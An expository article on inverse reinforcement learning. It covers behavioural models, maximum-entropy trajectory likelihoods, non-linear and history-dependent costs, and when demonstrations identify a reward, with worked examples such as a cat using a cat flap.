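# Inferring an objective from demonstrations when the cost is non-linear and depends on history

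## The problem: from observed behaviour to an objective

Inverse optimal control, or inverse reinforcement learning, is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from records of its behaviour. It reverses the more familiar forward problem, in which an engineer writes down an objective and an algorithm searches for behaviour that serves it. Control engineers tend to use the first name and computer scientists the second, though *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) treats them as names for one problem and suggests that "inverse optimal control" is more accurate.

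The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour is recorded. It may be a person, an animal or a machine, and researchers often call it the "expert". Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence about an objective. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) groups them under reward learning with pairwise comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two courses of events.

Researchers in many fields infer objectives from behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who observe workers choosing between job offers, health economists who try to infer from treatment decisions how a doctor weighs risk against benefit, and engineers who record helicopter pilots. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a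 route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the model's recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

### States, actions and costs

Most work on the problem models the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. For a driver, the state might be the junction she has reached and the action the road she takes out of it. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as the driver's whole journey.

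The objective enters as a cost, a number that the demonstrator supposedly keeps low. Much of the literature speaks of rewards, which the agent keeps high. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, $r = -c$, and nothing hangs on the choice. In the usual set-up the agent pays $c(s,a)$ at each step, and the total for a trajectory is

$$C(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, c(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 10 that falls three steps from now counts as 7.29. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, which causes no problem if every trajectory has a fixed end. This kind of step-by-step cost is memoryless, or Markovian, because it depends only on the current state and action.

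### Where the question came from

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem for control engineering, which is to find every cost (engineers call it a "performance index") for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a fixed rule that turns measurements into control signals. Kalman gave a complete analysis for the case where the system and the control law are both linear with constant coefficients, the controller can measure every state variable, the cost is quadratic with constant coefficients, and there is a single control signal.

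A year later Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, turned the question on people. Engineers already described a human operator tracking a target as someone who optimises, but could not say what. Obermayer and Muckler took equations that other researchers had fitted to human operators, treated each one as a control law, and computed the cost that it would minimise. Their simplest case fits on a line. Let $x$ be the quantity that the operator wants at zero, let it decay by itself at rate $a$, and let the operator apply the control $u = -Kx$. That control is optimal for the cost $\int (Q x^2 + u^2)\,dt$ when

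$$Q = K(K + 2a).$$

So the gain $K$, which an observer can measure, gives $Q$, the weight that the operator puts on error relative to effort.

The results were worse for harder tracking tasks. Some of the weights were negative, which would imply that the operator wanted more error, and Obermayer and Muckler found little consistency in the data. They offered explanations that did not question the operators' competence. People may minimise something other than a quadratic cost, such as the absolute size of the error, or the fitted equations may have omitted quantities the operators were responding to. They also saw that Kalman needed his restrictions because, with a free choice of loss function, one can make any control system count as optimal, even an unstable one.

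Engineers kept working on the linear-quadratic case, and according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Boyd and colleagues characterised its general form in 1994. The version studied in computer science began in 1998, when Stuart Russell posed the question for machine learning. He pointed out that humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can look up, and that people often know which factors matter to them without knowing how they trade one against another. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first formulation for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Because this set is large, their algorithms use a heuristic to choose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies.

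People concerned with specifying human values took up the problem because objectives written by hand easily go wrong. In an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. Even for small industrial tasks, the right reward can be awkward to write; Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the insertion of a peg into a hole, judged from camera images. If a machine could infer the objective from what people do, nobody would have to write it down. Russell proposed in 2019 that AI systems should learn what individual humans value and take their objectives from that. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that people value things in many different ways, and someone has to decide which of these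 the machine should learn.

The proposed inference is also far more demanding than Kalman's. *IRL in General Environments* points out that typical algorithms assume an environment with finitely many states and no hidden history. These algorithms also often leave open how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions.

### Copying the demonstrator and understanding the demonstrator

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe an observer who sees a policy that a demonstrator computed from an unknown reward. The observer has to produce a reward as similar as possible to the unknown one "in some relevant sense". What counts as relevant depends on which of two quite different uses the observer has for the reward.

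One reason to infer an objective is to copy the demonstrator's behaviour. An engineer who wants a car to drive like a good driver does not care whether the inferred cost matches the driver's own, as long as the car drives well. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

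This sounds paradoxical, but the reason is simple. Suppose the true cost is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, $c(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ might list minutes spent, fuel burnt and lane changes made, and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The expected total cost of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\xi)] = \theta \cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

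The second factor is the policy's expected feature totals, and an observer can estimate the demonstrator's totals from the record. A learner that matches them has the same expected cost as the demonstrator whatever $\theta$ is, so it can do well even if its estimate of $\theta$ is badly wrong. This guarantee requires the cost to be linear in the feature totals. If the true cost is some other function of the trajectory, two policies can have the same expected feature totals but different expected costs.

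Another goal is to recover the demonstrator's actual objective, in which case a wrong cost that yields the right behaviour is a failure. Economists often need the actual objective to predict what people would do under rules that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so a model that only summarises how Danes buy cars is little help in predicting the effect of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues, as described by Rawat and Rust, instead estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what the same owners would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. That conclusion depends on having the preferences right, as does the hope of learning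 human values from behaviour, which is the main purpose Skalse and Abate have in mind.

### Three rules from cost to behaviour

Nobody can read a cost off behaviour without assuming how costs produce behaviour. That assumption is the behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate count three as standard. All three use the value of an action, so it needs a definition first. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected discounted reward of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally ever after:

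$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\Big].$$

**Exact optimality.** The demonstrator only ever takes an action with the highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\text{ only if }\; Q^*(s,a) = \max_b Q^*(s,b).$$

Ng and Russell worked with this model, which makes no allowance for mistakes. If a driver misses her turning, the observer must assume that missing it was among the best things she could have done, and must find a cost under which this is true.

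**Boltzmann choice.** The demonstrator takes every action with some probability and better actions with more:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,b)\big)}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses good actions. With $\beta$ near 0 the choice is close to random, and as $\beta$ grows the model approaches exact optimality. At $\beta = 1$, if one of two actions is better by 2 units, the demonstrator takes it 88% of the time. Oddly, the demonstrator can err at any step but plans as if it will make no later errors, because $Q^*$ assumes optimal choices after the current step.

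**Maximum causal entropy.** Here the demonstrator's own randomness is part of its plan. It maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, and $\alpha > 0$ is the weight of the bonus. The best policy again has the exponential form, with a "soft" action value in place of $Q^*$:

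$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,b)/\alpha\big)},$$

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_b \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',b)/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

The only change from $Q^*$ is that a smoothed maximum replaces the maximum. This favours situations in which several actions would do nearly as well as the best one. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with two train journeys, one direct and the other slightly faster but with connections. Missing a connection makes the second journey slower than the first. A perfect traveller takes the connections, while someone who knows that she sometimes misses trains may well prefer the direct service. The entropy bonus roughly captures her reasoning.

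Gleave and Toyer give a more practical argument for the bonus. With it, every set of demonstrations has a nonzero probability, so inference can proceed even when the demonstrations are imperfect. This matters because human demonstrators often perform suboptimally in complicated tasks.

Economists derived the same formula from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the person never randomises. At each step, every available action carries a private shock, a bonus or penalty that the person can see and the observer cannot, and the person takes the action with the best total. If these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choices look to the observer exactly like the exponential rule. Kang proves that the two models give the same action values, policy and distribution over recorded trajectories when the shocks are independent with mean zero and unit scale, and the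 exponential rule has $\alpha = 1$.

This is convenient for imitation, because each field can borrow the other's algorithms, but somewhat awkward for anyone who wants the demonstrator's real objective. If a demonstrator chooses the worse-looking action 12% of the time, the record does not show whether she was being erratic or had a good reason that the observer did not see. Rawat and Rust lean towards hidden reasons, at least for people. They write that, from an economist's standpoint, it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

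All three models are simplifications, and how much damage they do when they are wrong is a large question of its own.

### The probability of a whole trajectory

There is a more compact way to write the noisy kind of model, and it suits the present subject better because it does not mention individual steps at all. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008 under the name of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The probability that the demonstrator produces a trajectory falls exponentially with its cost:

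$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{-C(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{-C(\xi')}.$$

Two trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.72. The normalising constant $Z$, or partition function, is the sum of the exponentials over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

The exponential is not arbitrary. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents it as a response to the fact that infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour. Among all distributions over trajectories that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the data. The solution to that constrained problem has the exponential form. Fitting the cost then becomes ordinary maximum likelihood: choose the cost that makes the demonstrations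 most probable. Each demonstration $\xi$ contributes

$$\log P(\xi) = -C(\xi) - \log Z.$$

The first term rewards a cost that is low on what the demonstrator did, and the second penalises one that is low everywhere. The second term is hard to compute because, with ten actions and twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ action sequences to sum over. In practice, researchers estimate $Z$ from a sample of trajectories, and the choice of sample matters a good deal.

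For stochastic environments, *X-MEN* (2022) gives the usual extension, which multiplies $e^{-C(\xi)}$ by the probability that the environment makes the required transitions. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a sure cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. The expected costs are the same, so maximum causal entropy gives each option a probability of one half. In the whole-trajectory form, the sure option has weight $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and the gamble has weight $\tfrac12(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.509$, so the agent gambles 79% of the time. The formula also implies that 98% of those gambles cost 0, even though the agent has no control over the outcome and the true probability is one half.

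Plain entropy counts the environment's randomness along with the agent's. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes causal entropy as a fix that removes the bonus for the environment's randomness, so the model no longer favours places just because they are unpredictable. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the plain and causal entropy models are identical when each action has only one possible outcome, the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting.

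### Non-linear costs and costs with a memory

In the whole-trajectory formula, $C(\xi)$ can be any function of the trajectory. It does not have to be a weighted sum of features or a sum over steps.

A non-linear cost is one that is not a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. For example, an observer might describe the journey of someone travelling to a nine o'clock job interview by its fare and arrival time. No weighted sum of these two features can represent the traveller's cost, because it adds the same amount for each minute of delay. Arriving at 8.50 instead of 8.40 makes no difference to this traveller, but arriving at 9.09 instead of 8.59 may lose them the job. A linear cost would have worked if the observer had included "late for the interview" as a feature, so whether a cost is linear depends partly on the choice of features. A flexible function such as a neural network is attractive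 because nobody has to think of the right features beforehand.

A history-dependent (non-Markovian) cost depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current state and action. Taking a daily tablet, for example, is good if the patient has not yet taken today's and bad if they have, but the bottle and the act of swallowing look the same in both cases. If the patient ticks a calendar after each tablet, the calendar becomes part of the state, and the cost then depends only on the current state and action. Without the calendar, the only record of whether the patient has taken today's tablet is their memory, if they remember.

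Non-linearity and dependence on history are independent properties. The interview cost is non-linear but depends only on the arrival time, so computing it requires no memory. A cost of one unit for every repeated tablet requires memory of earlier tablets, but it is linear once "repeated tablet" is included as a feature.

### An example with two letters

A very small example shows all of this in numbers. An agent picks a letter, A or B, and then picks again. The environment keeps no record of the first pick, so the state looks the same both times. There is no discounting and no chance. The total costs are 0 for AB, 2 for AA, 2 for BA and 3 for BB. The normalising constant is

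$$Z = e^{0} + e^{-2} + e^{-2} + e^{-3} = 1.320,$$

and dividing each exponential by it gives the probabilities in the fourth column. The last column shows what Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ would produce from the same costs, for a demonstrator who remembers the first pick.

| Picks | Cost | exp(−cost) | Whole-trajectory probability | Boltzmann probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0 | 1.000 | 0.757 | 0.776 |
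| AA | 2 | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| BA | 2 | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.087 |
| BB | 3 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.032 |

An exactly optimal demonstrator would pick AB every time. Maximum causal entropy with $\alpha = 1$ gives the fourth column, because the environment is deterministic. The Boltzmann column differs a little, most visibly for BA. Before the first pick, the Boltzmann agent compares only the lowest cost that can follow each letter, 0 after A and 2 after B. It ignores that a slip after B adds only one unit to the cost, whereas a slip after A adds two.

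The cost in this example depends on history. Suppose instead that each pick had its own cost, which could depend on the letter and on whether it was picked first or second. The totals for AA and BB together would then include each of the four possible costs once: A first, A second, B first and B second. The totals for AB and BA together would include the same four costs, so the two sums would have to be equal. They are 5 and 2, so no memoryless cost on this state can produce these totals.

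The dependence also appears in the record. After picking A, the demonstrator picks B 88% of the time, but after picking B, only 27%, even though the environment is in the same state in both cases. One pick therefore affects the next through something inside the demonstrator that the observer cannot see.

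## What perfect data leave undetermined when the cost has no memory

Suppose an observer has watched a demonstrator long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. She also knows how the environment responds to each action, and her behavioural model is correct. Even with no statistical error, many different memoryless costs fit what she knows. How many depends on the behavioural model and on whether she can watch the same demonstrator under different conditions. Costs that depend on history are even more ambiguous. The results are easiest to state for rewards.

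### A demonstrator who never errs

Ng and Russell's condition concerns an exactly optimal demonstrator and a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state. Label the actions so that the demonstrator takes $a_1$ in every state, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The demonstrator's value, meaning its expected discounted reward from each state, satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so

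$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next. Action $a_1$ is therefore optimal if it leads, on average, to states at least as good as those that any other action leads to: $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this step from the definition of optimality. Substituting for $V$ gives the condition

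$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where the inequality must hold in every state. If $R = 0$, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the demonstrator did. An agent that cares about nothing has no reason to behave differently.

One might hope to throw out the zero reward and be left with something sensible, but the ambiguity goes much further. Let the reward depend on the action too, let $v(s)$ be the value of acting optimally from state $s$, and let $e(s,a)$ be the amount by which action $a$ falls short of the best action there. Then

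$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - e(s,a).$$

The shortfall $e$ is zero for every action the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the rest. The observer can learn nothing else about it from behaviour. With ten states, five actions and one observed action per state, she can choose ten values of $v$ and forty shortfalls. The reward also consists of fifty numbers, so perfect data constrain it only through inequalities.

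For example, a reward of 1 for the action the demonstrator took in each state and 0 for any other is always consistent with the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write that any positive rewards for the demonstrated actions will do, but this is slightly too strong. If the reward in one state is large enough, an agent in another state will give up its own reward to get there. Using the same reward in every state avoids this problem.

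### Mistakes show how much an action matters

A demonstrator who sometimes errs is more informative. Under maximum causal entropy with entropy weight $\alpha$, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$. Write $v(s)$ for the smoothed maximum $\alpha \log \sum_b \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,b)/\alpha)$, which is the demonstrator's value in state $s$. Taking logarithms of the policy gives

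$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - v(s).$$

Substituting $Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ and rearranging gives the formula of Cao and colleagues (who write $\lambda$ for $\alpha$):

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

This is the formula for the optimal demonstrator with $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ in place of $-e(s,a)$. The observer can now read the shortfalls from how often the demonstrator takes each action, instead of guessing them. At $\alpha = 1$, if the demonstrator takes one action four times as often as another, their values differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

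She still does not know $v$, and Cao and colleagues proved that any function of the state is consistent with the observed policy. For any choice of $v$, the formula defines a reward under which an action is worth $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The smoothed maximum of this over actions is $v(s) + \alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities sum to one. The chosen $v$ therefore satisfies the equation for the demonstrator's value. That equation has only one solution when $\gamma < 1$, so $v$ is the demonstrator's value under this reward, and the resulting policy is the observed one.

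Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A reward on $n$ states and $k$ actions has $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, so $n$ numbers remain undetermined, one for each state. With ten states and five actions, the observer now has forty equations, instead of none, for fifty unknowns.

Boltzmann choice also leaves $v$ arbitrary. The first term of the formula becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(\pi(a \mid s)/\max_b \pi(b \mid s)\big)$, because the Boltzmann policy depends on the ordinary optimal value. Skalse and Abate include Boltzmann choice in their analysis and point out that earlier work on this kind of ambiguity did not.

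### A cat and a cat flap

Suppose a cat is either indoors or outdoors, and at each step it either stays or goes through the flap. It stays 80% of the time when indoors and 50% of the time when outdoors. Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The formula gives one reward for each choice of $v$. The table compares two choices of $v(\text{outdoors})$, with $v(\text{indoors}) = 0$ in both.

| Place | Action | Probability | Reward if v(outdoors) = 4 | Reward if v(outdoors) = −4 |
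|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Indoors | Push | 0.2 | −3.61 | 0.39 |
| Outdoors | Stay | 0.5 | 1.31 | −2.69 |
| Outdoors | Push | 0.5 | 3.31 | −4.69 |

The cat loves being outdoors but dislikes going out if $v(\text{outdoors}) = 4$, and hates being outdoors but rather enjoys going out if $v(\text{outdoors}) = -4$. Both rewards produce the same behaviour. When the cat that loves the outdoors is indoors, staying is worth −0.22, and pushing is worth −3.61 plus half of 4, which is −1.61. The difference is 1.39, so the cat stays four times as often as it pushes. For the cat that hates the outdoors, pushing is worth 0.39 minus 2, which is also −1.61, so watching the two cats for longer would not help anyone tell them apart.

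### Potential shaping and rewards for where one lands

The two rewards in the table differ by an amount of the form

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $\Phi$ is a function of the state, here 0 indoors and 8 outdoors. Changing a reward in this way is potential shaping. It works like a deposit that an agent receives on arriving in a state and has to pay back, adjusted for discounting, when it moves on. Over a whole trajectory the payments cancel, except for $\Phi(s_0)$ at the start, which the agent's choices cannot affect. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator in a known environment, the formula of Cao and colleagues adds the converse: if two rewards on states and actions give the same policy, they differ by shaping.

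A further ambiguity appears if the reward can also depend on the next state. Suppose the flap is faulty and opens only half the time. If the cat gets an extra 5 when it opens and loses 5 when it jams, the expected reward for pushing stays the same, and so does the cat's behaviour. If an action can lead to $m$ different states, the observer can change $m - 1$ of the rewards freely and set the last one to keep the expected reward the same. Cao and colleagues average over next states at the outset, which loses no generality for predicting behaviour in one fixed environment. Skalse and Abate keep the next state in the reward and argue that this reveals structure that the earlier analyses miss.

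The distinction matters when the environment changes. Shaping written with the state the agent actually reaches, as $\Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s')$, cancels along every trajectory whatever the transition probabilities are, so this ambiguity is harmless in every environment. The change of plus or minus 5 cancels only while the flap opens exactly half the time, so it is harmless only where the observer collected her data.

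Doubling the reward also does not change the behavior of an exactly optimal demonstrator, so an observer cannot recover the reward's scale from that behavior. A noisy demonstrator becomes more reliable if its reward doubles while $\alpha$ stays fixed, but its policy depends only on the ratio $r/\alpha$. An observer who does not know $\alpha$ therefore cannot recover the scale in this case either.

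### What economists already knew

Economists had worked out most of this two decades earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied people whose choices look random because of private shocks. They credit John Rust with showing in 1994 that such models are in general not identified, and they worked out how much more the analyst must assume. In a two-period model, the choice data determine the utilities once the analyst has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference alternative. If any of these three changes, other utilities will fit the same data.

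Behaviour does not determine the discount factor, which Cao and colleagues take as known. Setting $v = 0$ everywhere in their formula gives $r = \alpha \log \pi$, which does not contain $\gamma$. Any policy that gives every action positive probability could therefore belong to an agent that ignores the future and likes each action in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Magnac and Thesmar attribute this observation to Charles Manski.

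The usual remedy in economics is to assume the reward of one action in each state. If the cat's reward for staying is zero both indoors and outdoors, the formula gives $v(\text{indoors}) = 0.45$ and $v(\text{outdoors}) = 1.39$. The rewards for pushing are then −1.86 for going out and 0.47 for coming in. Kang proves that this works generally and calls the assumption a normalisation, because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent.

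The choice of which reward to set still has consequences. If the observer had set the reward for pushing to zero instead, she would have found a reward of 1.08 for staying indoors. The two answers fit the same data but predict different behavior for a cat that ignores the future, which would go out 14% of the time under the first and 25% under the second. Setting a reward is much more convincing if the analyst has outside knowledge of its value. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, for example, the reference action is replacing the engine, so the analyst can use the engine's price.

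### A second discount factor or a second environment

The formula combines immediate reward with the value of what comes next. To separate them, the observer needs to see behaviour under the same reward but other conditions. Suppose a second cat has the same reward as the first but ignores the future, so its discount factor is zero. When indoors, this cat goes out only 3% of the time if the reward is the one with $v(\text{outdoors}) = 4$, and 65% of the time if it is the one with $v(\text{outdoors}) = -4$. Its behaviour determines the difference between $v(\text{outdoors})$ and $v(\text{indoors})$, and therefore the whole reward up to an added constant. The constant can't be recovered, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any choice.

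Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They gave their program the exact policy for $\gamma = 0.95$ and the exact transition probabilities, and started it from six random points. Each time it found a wrong reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly. When they added the policy that the true reward produces at $\gamma = 0.25$, the program consistently recovered that reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

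A change in the environment can also distinguish the two preferences. Suppose the flap starts to jam half the time, the cat learns this, and $\gamma$ stays at 0.5. An indoor cat that loves the outdoors now pushes 11% of the time, while one that hates it pushes about 35% of the time.

How different must the second environment be? Write the formula once for each demonstrator, with values $v_1$ and $v_2$. The reward is the same in both, so setting the two expressions equal gives

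$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')] = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

This is one linear equation for each state and action, and there are $2|S|$ unknowns, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

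$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1,$$

where $T^i_a$ is the transition matrix for action $a$ in environment $i$. One short of full rank is the most anyone can hope for, because of the constant. For the cat, the required rank is 3. A normal flap paired with a jamming one reaches it, but two normal flaps give only 2.

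The condition is easy to meet in artificial problems. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the necessary rank of 35. A grid with 100 squares also met it, whether they changed the amount of random movement or only the discount factor. In practice, an observer has to estimate the transition matrices, and small errors can make a deficient matrix appear to have enough rank. To guard against this, they require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the estimation error and $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

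A more serious obstacle is that many real problems include something that affects the agent but that the agent cannot affect, such as the weather or the state of the market. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators can then identify the reward, even if the weather behaves differently for each of them. For example, a farmer who enjoys sunshine gets more reward on sunny days, but she cannot bring more of them, so her enjoyment does not change how she farms. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which every action sends the agent to a random state. Even if one state is worth 10 more than any other, the agent will still choose its actions uniformly at random.

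In a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, but identification needed 799. They could recover the reward only by assuming that it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, which requires knowing the right features in advance.

The problem is simpler for the quadratic costs of classical control theory. Cao and colleagues analysed a one-dimensional system with linear dynamics and random noise, much like the ones Kalman studied. If the reward is quadratic, $v$ must be too, which leaves only two free numbers apart from the constant. Two demonstrators with different discount factors always determine both. Obermayer and Muckler needed only one human operator in 1965 because they had already fixed the weight on effort at 1 and excluded terms that mixed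 effort with error.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the observer knows that the reward depends on the state alone, one demonstrator may be enough. The formula must then give the same reward for every action in a state, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_a[v(s')] - \mathbb{E}_b[v(s')]\big).$$

The agent prefers one action to another only because of where it leads. In a deterministic environment, the observer can therefore calculate the difference in value between two destinations from the ratio of the agent's probabilities of choosing them. If such comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the observer knows $v$ up to a constant, and therefore the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary. The result extends to random environments in which the actions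 are varied enough. Rolland and colleagues point out that the general condition on the transition matrices is also exactly the condition under which two discount factors are enough to identify a reward that depends on actions.

The assumption that reward depends only on the state is convenient, but it can be false, and the data can show this. Indoors, the cat's choices imply that $v(\text{outdoors})$ is 2.77 lower than $v(\text{indoors})$. Outdoors, the cat is indifferent between staying and pushing the flap, which implies that the two values are equal. No reward on states alone fits both results, so the cat must care about the flap itself or about something else the model leaves out.

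Identification also fails if every morning state leads to an evening state and every evening state leads to a morning state. Adding 1 to the reward in each morning state and subtracting $1/\gamma$ in each evening state changes the total discounted reward by 0 from a morning state and by $-1/\gamma$ from an evening state, whatever the agent does. The change therefore has no effect on the agent's behaviour, so demonstrations cannot show whether the agent prefers mornings.

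### Tasks with a known end

A deadline can take the place of a second discount factor. On the last step of a task, the agent chooses by immediate reward alone. One step earlier, it also considers the reward on the next step, and so on. If the reward is the same at every step and the agent knows when the task ends, the observer can see from the changes in its policy how it trades present reward against future reward.

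Kim, Shiragur and colleagues worked out when perfect data are enough to recover the reward for each state and action, for maximum-entropy demonstrators in deterministic environments. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so perfect data always determine the difference in total reward between any two trajectories from the same starting point. Recovering the individual rewards means solving a system of linear equations, one per trajectory, which requires a sufficiently varied set of trajectories.

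Their condition uses a graph with a node for each pair of state and action, and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every node is reachable from every other, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant, for all long enough tasks, if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. The world of mornings and evenings doesn't meet the condition because all its cycles have even length. The cat's world meets it because the cat can stay where it is, and a single action that leaves the agent in place creates a cycle of length one. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists who want to know what a mouse values use a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

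Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments and to tasks with a known final reward. They also showed that if the reward may vary from step to step, the observer can again choose the value function freely at every step before the last. A task with a deadline also takes more data to learn from than one that goes on forever, because the observer has to learn a separate policy for each number of steps remaining, which requires many complete runs.

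### Demonstrators who do not discount exponentially

Potential shaping cancels because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor $\gamma$. But Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature suggesting that hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly, describes people better. In separate work in 2024, they showed that the behaviour of demonstrators with non-exponential discounting generally does not contain enough information to identify even the correct optimal policy.

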